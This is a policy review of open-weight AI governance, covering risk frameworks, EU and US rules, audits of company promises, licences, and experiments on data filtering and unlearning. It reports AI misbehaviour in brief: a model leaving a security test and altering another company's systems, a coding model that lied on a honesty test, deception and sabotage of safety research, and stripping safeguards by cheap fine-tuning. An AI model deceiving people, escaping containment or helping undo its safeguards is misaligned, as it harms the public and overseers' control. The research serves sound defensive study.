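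- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Examples include good cybersecurity and compulsory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth how much of it society can absorb.

The framework calls for lower capability thresholds for open weights because publication removes the controls on use and exposes the model to all four groups of users at once. It gives no numbers for this, but an invented example shows why an ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model, and its safeguards stop 900 of them. If the developer publishes the same model and its refusal training stops only 300, seven times as many attempts go ahead. The total expected harm would then stay the same only if each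 attempt were one-seventh as likely to succeed with the published model.

The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or offering only a hosted service while it evaluates the weights. The framework's example is Z.ai's gradual release of GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer should suspend or postpone the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, only other people can still reduce the risk, for example by removing copies from download sites or strengthening defences.

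The framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. It recommends weighing the four dimensions together instead of setting a test for each, and allows for different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. Societal resilience is particularly hard to apply because, under the framework, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, yet people in both can download it. A cautious developer would have to consider the least protected countries its model might reach, which could rule out many releases.

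The framework's lower thresholds are also in some tension with its advice on testing. It recommends the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well behind them. This saves effort where a release adds little. But as the best closed models improve, a model of any given ability will fall further behind them without becoming less dangerous. The framework partly addresses this by asking developers to review their thresholds periodically as small increases in risk accumulate.

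The framework is a set of recommendations with no signatories, inspections or penalties, and it does not bind even Z.ai. However, its recommendations resemble official Chinese guidance. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about its risks and their own responsibilities.

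### European duties and the open-source exemption

The EU AI Act is binding and applies to companies outside Europe that offer their models there. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a level that many leading models exceed.

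The open-source exemption is narrow. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for downstream firms, but must still comply with the copyright and training-data duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models have the same basic duties as hosted ones. A smaller model may also fail to qualify if its licence is restrictive.

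A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. According to the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The companies still choose the levels, so the code works much like the if-then frameworks. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but that did not exempt it from the Act.

The code also exempts signatories from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. This makes sense if a thief could download something better, but one developer's release can lower the required protection for many other companies' models, including models with dangerous specialised abilities that the public one may lack.

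Someone who changes a model can become its legal provider. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* summarises the test as whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

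Few downstream developers use close to a third of the computing power that trained the original model. Training requires roughly six calculations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, so if someone retrains all the weights, the share equals the number of new tokens divided by the number of original training tokens. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a user fine-tunes all its weights on 10 million, the user adds less than one-millionth of the original computing power. Reaching a third would require 5 trillion tokens.

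The computing-power threshold sensibly exempts a clinic or a small lender from the duties of a large AI company. But it also exempts most people who remove a model's safety training, because doing so usually takes very little computing power. An uncensored copy may well pose a greater systemic risk than the original, and the threshold does not measure that risk.

The EU addressed fake sexual images by banning a use of AI instead of setting a capability threshold. A ban on apps that create fake nude images took effect in December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). None of the eight company frameworks in METR's comparison lists such images among its main threats, although Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models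 had added considerably to this danger. The ban will probably be much easier to enforce against an app with customers and a payment system than against someone running an image model on a laptop.

### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (quoted by METR). The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. The law has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

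SB 53 makes it illegal to publish a framework and then ignore it, but does not set the level of danger at which a developer must act. It requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds, so a company could comply while using the same threshold for hosted and downloadable models. The revenue limit also exempts hobbyists and most small firms that modify a model from the framework requirement.

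Some companies keep their voluntary safety framework separate from the document they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May to meet the Californian and European rules, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis of its wider safety practices, some of which exceed legal requirements. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate document. A company may be willing to promise more if it cannot be fined for every failure, but breaking a promise in the voluntary document may not break the law, even if the promise concerns the same model.

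### The American review leaves out open weights

The US government began a voluntary review of powerful models in 2026. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June lets companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release. On 4 August the White House showed major AI companies how the review would work. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, cites people familiar with the plan who said the review covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, but that an open-weight model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

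The latest detailed accounts, from August and September, still describe open weights as outside the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* reports that the White House had still not published the framework in September, so people without access to the text cannot check exactly what the review excludes. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that saw the framework in advance included few open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it made public.

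The exemption makes little difference while open-weight models fall below the review's capability threshold, because the review would not cover them anyway. Once one reaches the threshold, the exemption removes the review when it is most useful. In June, after a report of a way around their safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic took them offline for all users for more than two weeks. The government could not have cut off access to downloaded copies in this way.

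In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for ending the exemption. He points out that models can behave dangerously in ordinary use whether or not their weights are public. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's mistake, then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the model from the same testing.

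Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when people can remove them in minutes. That is a good reason to test the model both with and without its safeguards, rather than skip testing. Opponents also argue that banning a model that failed testing would mainly burden law-abiding American companies, because copies would spread worldwide almost immediately.

MacCarthy responds that most people get models from large download sites or rented computers, which US law can regulate. A ban could therefore make dangerous models harder to find, as laws against other illegal goods do. Like removals from Hugging Face, a ban would deter casual users more than people who already have a copy. MacCarthy recognises that foreign companies and computers are harder to regulate, and proposes cooperating with China on specific shared dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks the US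 would have more influence in those talks if it required every model sold there, open or closed, to pass the same review.

The White House also obtained a broader set of voluntary promises, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments apply to companies rather than particular models, so they could cover decisions about open weights that the review misses, at least at Meta, Nvidia and the other signatories that publish weights. That will depend largely on whether the January standards require auditors to examine a planned open release separately from a hosted one.

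## Audits of company promises, usage policies and licences

The White House accord of September 2026 requires outside auditors, unlike the promises that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. Independent researchers had to work out from public documents whether the companies kept those earlier promises. Audits of this kind have found some apparently broken promises. They cover hosted models much better than downloaded ones, which developers usually control only through a licence and a usage policy that may not bind anyone.

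### Scoring companies on what they publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. For each company and item, two of the researchers separately looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

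OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies whose models produce no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points.

Some of the items matter particularly to people who download a model or build on one. Several of these concern red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

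| Practice | Companies that documented it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Listing unsuitable or forbidden uses | 15 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming by the company's own staff | 7 |
| Publishing the results of red-teaming | 5 |
| Red-teaming for every danger named in the commitments | 2 |

Nearly every company published a list of uses it considered unsuitable, but fewer than a third published red-teaming results. Amazon, for instance, described its methods but not its results. A firm choosing a model for a children's app could learn more from red-teaming results than from a list of unsuitable uses.

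Companies did worst on the security of their model weights. The three items scored were secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.

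This commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it stops applying once a company publishes them. None of the 30 items concerns what people can do with a model after fine-tuning it. A company could in principle score 100% and then publish a model whose safeguards users could quickly remove.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers several developers that publish their leading models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including a survey that five of the companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The highest possible score is 4.3, an A+.

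| Company | Overall score | Weights of its leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Closed; has published less capable models |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Closed; has published less capable models |
| Meta | 1.32 | Closed; has published earlier models |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Public |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Closed; has published less capable models |
| xAI | 0.65 | Closed; has published an early model |
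| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Public |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Public |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that publish their leading models, all scored below 1, but openness explains little of this directly. Only one indicator concerns whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. It is one of nine in its area, so it would have made up about 2% of the overall score if the experts had weighted everything equally. The scores were low more because the companies disclosed little and had published no safety frameworks. Z.ai's score also predates the open-weight framework it published with Concordia AI in November.

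A few indicators measure cooperation or opinion rather than safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The fine-tuning indicator is still the most relevant part of either audit for downloaded models. The Future of Life Institute reports no tamper-resistant safeguards in the published models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Google and Anthropic kept safety measures in place when customers fine-tuned certain models through a hosted service.

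### How far a disclosure score measures safety

A high score is good evidence of safety only if the company's documents are accurate, the practices they describe work, and those practices prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. The two audits mostly establish that the documents exist. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because companies rarely disclose that information.

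A low score can also mislead, because a company may have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is particularly reasonable for weight security, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company documented each of the three practices, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

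Some of the points are generous. Companies earned credit for a constructive step even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies have sometimes judged themselves even more leniently. Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce counted a programme that pays people for finding security flaws towards its commitments, but did not specify that the programme covered AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the seven original signatories for their own accounts, and six replied. It found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but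 less on sharing information and public reporting.

Much of the underlying evidence also comes from tests that the companies ran themselves. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that these tests had received almost no genuinely independent review, and that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people to cause harm. Without such trials, even complete and honest documents fall well short of showing that the safeguards they describe reduce misuse.

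Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether they changed anything because of a promise. Without that information, readers cannot tell from the scores what the White House commitments changed and what large companies would have done anyway. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety practices, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may have helped, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

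Disclosure can reduce some risks directly. If a developer reports that its model gives dangerous medical advice under pressure, a hospital can add a filter or choose another model. That benefit depends on downstream developers reading the documents.

### Broken, disputed and rewritten promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares companies' specific promises with what they do when they release a model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's findings on four developers.

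The clearest case is xAI's, because the company had set a numerical limit. Its framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher counters that a coding model that acts on its own may pose a greater risk of escaping human control.

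Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that further ones had confirmed the update's safety. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week, with separate documentation. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, in which case people used it for seven days before Google published an assessment.

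The dispute with OpenAI was about when its framework requires safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month, was OpenAI's first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required these safeguards and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests had not found that ability, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear.

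According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safeguards for the model included safety training, automated monitoring, vetted access to advanced abilities, and enforcement informed by intelligence about attackers. These mainly address misuse by customers, so they do not resolve the complaint about the model's own conduct. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating a breach of SB 53. Gallagher doubts that the law's maximum fine of $1 million deters anyone. She cites revenue of nearly $20 billion a year for Anthropic, a rate at which the company would take in $1 million in about half an hour.

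These three cases concern hosted models, where a developer can still run a missing test and add a safeguard. The same lapse matters more with open weights. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its safety framework. The framework at the time contained no promise to publish an assessment, so an auditor checking for broken promises would have had no breach to report.

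Companies can also avoid a breach by changing the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the old rules had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account still points to a drawback of strict promises when the company that makes them also tests its own models.

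Gallagher would prefer an outside body to write the minimum standards, as in financial accounting. She also presents an objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. His objection is strong against technical thresholds but much weaker against a simple rule, such as publishing an assessment before releasing a model's weights.

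### Usage policies among the most downloaded models

A company's promises do not necessarily accompany its models. Chae and colleagues surveyed the licences and model cards of 500 popular models, based on downloads as of 11 January 2026. Model cards are the documentation that developers publish with their models.

| Document or information | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
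| Explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 75.2% |
| Permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
| Reference to a usage policy | 21.2% |

The safety information in many model cards is of little use because it consists only of a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of the tests, the failures or the conditions under which the safeguards broke down. Developers also rarely disclose in the cards whether they trained a model on another model's answers, so a downstream firm often cannot tell where the model's refusal behaviour came from.

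The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a model's documentation contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many more of these terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Counting terms is a crude measure, but the result suggests that users put little pressure on developers to document risks.

The 21.2% of models with a visible usage policy consists of 17.8% with usage restrictions built into a custom licence and 3.4% from Google's Gemma family, which has a separate policy. Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so if Alibaba linked to the policy on each card, the share with a visible policy would rise to about 40%. Nearly half of those would be Qwen models, whose permissive licences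 would still conflict with the policy.

### Why a usage policy often fails to bind a downloader

Suppose a developer releases a model under the Apache 2.0 licence and posts a usage policy on its website that forbids fake product reviews. A marketing agency then downloads the model and uses it to write thousands of such reviews. The developer would face several obstacles in enforcing the policy.

**The agency never agreed to the policy.** A usage policy restricts what people may do, so it normally needs their agreement, unlike an open-source licence, which is a one-sided grant of permission and works without anyone accepting it. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, a 2014 case in which an American appeals court refused to hold an online shopper to terms that the website had merely linked to. The developer could make people click to accept the policy before downloading, which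 would help against the agency but not against someone who later got a copy from it.

**The agency may not have known about the policy.** A court may hold people to terms they had a fair opportunity to notice, but the developer can hardly argue that the agency had that opportunity if neither the download page nor the licence mentions the policy.

**The licence already permits the use.** Apache 2.0 does not restrict the purpose of use, and it sets out all the conditions for passing on copies, so the agency can reasonably reply that it relied on the licence. Another open-source licence would not help, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that restrict fields of use. Developers that want restrictions therefore write their own licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open-weight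 model whose licence prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation.

**The developer may not own anything it can license.** Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, because weights may be purely functional. Copyright applies to anyone who copies a work, whereas a contract binds only its parties. Without copyright, a licence gives users permission they did not need. A contract claim could also fail, because some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying material copyright does not protect. No court has settled the question for weights.

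The developer probably won't find out, because the agency runs the model on its own machines and the reviews may carry no sign of which model wrote them. Even a perfectly drafted licence would have this weakness.

Henderson and Lemley found in December 2024 that developers had suspended some accounts, but that none had asked a court for damages or an order to enforce its terms. Open image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always came with terms that would prohibit fake sexual images of real people, yet no developer had sued any of the many people who made such images. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models for this purpose, but under California's business laws rather than a model licence.

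Henderson and Lemley would generally prefer statutes to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, partly because private terms can also discourage honest research and stop competitors from building on a model's answers. They accept that weak terms leave developers with fewer tools against misuse. A statute is a better basis for punishing serious harm because it applies even to people who never accepted a licence, but the authorities still have to find offenders.

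### Meta's Llama and military use in China

Meta's licence for its Llama models avoids some of these problems. Meta wrote its own "community" licence and built the usage policy into it, so the policy does not conflict with a separate grant of unrestricted use. Chae and colleagues also found that Meta consistently supplied licensing information together with usage and safety disclosures. When the US government's NTIA asked in 2024 whether open models could harm fairness in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta presented the Llama 2 policy as a safeguard, replying that it "prohibits specific high risk use cases".

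The licence also prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes. If the allegations are correct, a clear ban in a custom licence did not stop a determined user. Even then, Llama may not have given China an important military advantage, because Chinese companies publish capable models of their own and a user who had obeyed the licence might have lost very little.

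Meta's possible responses were limited. It could terminate the user's licence, but the downloaded model would still work. If the user had posted a modified copy on Hugging Face, Meta could ask the site to remove it. It could screen applicants more carefully, but a military laboratory could get the file from someone who had already passed the check.

A lawsuit would be harder still. Meta would first need to identify the user and gather evidence from documents or witnesses, because it had no record of what people asked the model. For a contract claim, it would need to show that the user had accepted the licence. For a copyright claim, it would need to persuade a court that copyright protects weights. If it won in the United States, it would need China's cooperation to enforce the judgment against a user connected with China's armed forces.

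Meta has much more control over what it publishes next. By June 2026 it was withholding the weights of its leading model, Muse Spark, but planned to publish those of a later version. Withholding weights can limit access to new abilities, but it does not affect the Llama copies that people already have.

Companies may also change their rules. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the companies that once banned military applications and later sought defence partnerships. Even perfect compliance with a usage policy would not guarantee that a model stayed out of military use, because the company could later decide to allow it.

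### What terms can still do

Licences and usage policies work better on people who have something to lose by breaking them. A bank's lawyers may reject a model whose licence forbids the planned use, even if they doubt that the developer would sue. Clear terms can also help a well-meaning firm recognise that a use needs extra checks, especially if the model card describes the relevant failures.

Hosting platforms that set their own rules don't need to win a lawsuit to remove a model, limit access to it or make it harder to find. A published usage policy gives the platform a standard to apply and gives users grounds for a complaint. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms should also make people acknowledge safety warnings before downloading, and give more visibility to models with good documentation.

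Better drafting could fix some of the legal problems. Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 that includes the usage policy, requires a model card in place of the usual copyright notice, and covers rights other than copyright. This would remove the conflict between licence and policy and give people better notice of the restrictions, but it would not help developers find out how people use a model on their own computers. Warnings also tend to disappear as people modify and republish a model, so Chae and colleagues also propose further work on machine-readable records that would follow each copy.

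Legislation can make a licence term stronger. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees preserve hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. A developer that learns that a licensee has disabled the marking must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the duty to stop comes from the statute, it may apply even if copyright does not protect the weights, but it still depends on the developer learning about the change.

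Chae and colleagues treat the effect of documentation and usage terms on misuse as an open question. They propose comparing misuse rates over time between models for which these are more and less complete. The comparison would need care, because developers that write thorough terms may also train safer models, and people planning serious misuse may choose a model for its abilities without reading its licence.

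## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

Researchers test the safeguards in a model's weights by attacking them, usually with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on the material the safeguard was meant to keep from it. They measure the effort of an attack in tokens of training text or in training steps. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

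Casper and colleagues conclude in their review that refusal training takes few resources to remove, and people have already published thousands of models with their safeguards disabled. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Two other defences target that knowledge. Developers can filter it out of the training data, or they can train a finished model to lose it and resist relearning it.

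### Filtering the training data

The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, aiming for models that knew little of the biology most useful for making weapons. As a harmless proxy for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques.

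The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 relevant papers. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to remove. Because it processed so few documents, the classifier used only 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

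The team erred on the side of removing too much. In the main phase of training, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist had flagged (8.4% of the total). In a shorter final phase, a strong version of the filter again discarded everything flagged (9.4%), while a weaker version used the classifier to keep about half of the flagged documents.

It was hard to measure what the models did not know, because always picking the longest answer to the original questions would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering had no noticeable effect on the models' common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension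 or general knowledge outside biology.

The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered subjects. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after training withstood. This is probably because fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a model has only learned to suppress, but has to teach a filtered model from scratch.

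### What it costs to undo filtering

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill for 100 steps can continue for a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would take about ten hours on a single data-centre processor and cost around $50.

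That price assumes the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the main obstacle, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because they could fine-tune their models on a ready-made collection. Nobody has established how good an attacker's data would have to be.

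Filtering therefore probably works best against people who lack the expertise to assemble the data, and a knowledgeable model would help those people most. A well-funded laboratory could gather the data but may not much need the model's help. As with uncensored models, the protection weakens once someone with the expertise publishes a retrained copy.

### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer that has already trained its model. Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on a forbidden subject produces something close to random noise in its internal calculations, while its processing of other text stays the same. Circuit breaking, the main method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering,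 similarly diverts the internal activity that harmful text triggers.

Tamper-resistant training is more ambitious and aims to make the knowledge hard to restore. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves little. Ideally, removing the safeguard would take about as much effort as training a new model.

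Developers of these methods have often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps and many failed within dozens. Each step usually covers several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. At 16 examples a step, as in the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. But anyone who can fine-tune a model can run several hundred steps with little trouble.

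The results are disappointing partly because developers train against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can choose any. A defence that withstands one kind of fine-tuning may fail when the attacker changes the settings or the data, or edits the weights directly. Defences that hold up for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a well-known tamper-resistance method, partly because earlier testers had found both problems with it.

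Unlearning methods such as circuit breaking perform much better when nobody tampers with the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well before any fine-tuning. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the models could not compare the answers. A developer that tested only the original model could reasonably conclude that the two defences were equally good, but this would be badly wrong once someone fine-tuned the released model.

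Filtering's advantage also varies between experiments, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* is not a general rule. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, another harmless substitute, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU. Filtering individual medical words and phrases instead raised this to 13 times.

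O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. They had another model rewrite scientific papers to include errors and added the results to the training data. This slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the test answers.

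### Losing a safeguard by accident

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may unintentionally restore dangerous knowledge. The credit-risk and medical assistants described earlier lost some of their refusals this way, and unlearned knowledge can return just as easily. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

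O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of accident by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, because ordinary fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge. The filtered models showed no increase in knowledge of the restricted biology, since such fine-tuning can't supply facts that were never in the model.

The difficulty of obtaining dangerous text is a barrier to deliberate attacks only for models trained on filtered data. Attackers have to find the missing material to undo filtering, whereas a few harmless documents can be enough to undo unlearning.

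Filtering protects honest downstream developers from one kind of accident. It would stop a hospital from unknowingly restoring knowledge about weapons, but it would not have stopped the credit-risk assistant from justifying discrimination, because that behaviour did not depend on specialist facts that a developer could have removed. The lender would still need to test the fine-tuned model and perhaps repair it.

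### Dangerous text supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract first. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the processing of such text wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination protected against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

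How much this weakness matters depends on how much the model helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper can also read it themselves, so the model may give them little extra help. Casper and colleagues are less reassured. Human experts are better than novices at finding information in their field, and a model trained on the subject may have the same advantage over one that was not. If so, filtering would still make a model with a search tool less useful to an attacker, but nobody appears to have tested this in large models.

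### Attitudes are harder to filter than facts

Filtering training data seems to work much better on knowledge than on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective for broad fields than for narrower behaviours. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data and then gave the models ordinary safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

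O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Answering a technical question about a virus requires precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. It may even need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

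Filtering training data also raises the worry that the model will be harder to train to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with individual medical words filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused other questions nearly as often as medical ones.

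The successful model had probably learned to recognise unfamiliar words. This is enough to refuse a whole subject but less useful for telling topics within it apart, since the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer that filtered out virology might therefore struggle to get the model to refuse questions about weapons but answer questions about vaccines.

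### Cybersecurity and other overlapping knowledge

Filtering is especially difficult for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that can't recognise a security flaw can't help someone repair it. Much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people use these models. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence.

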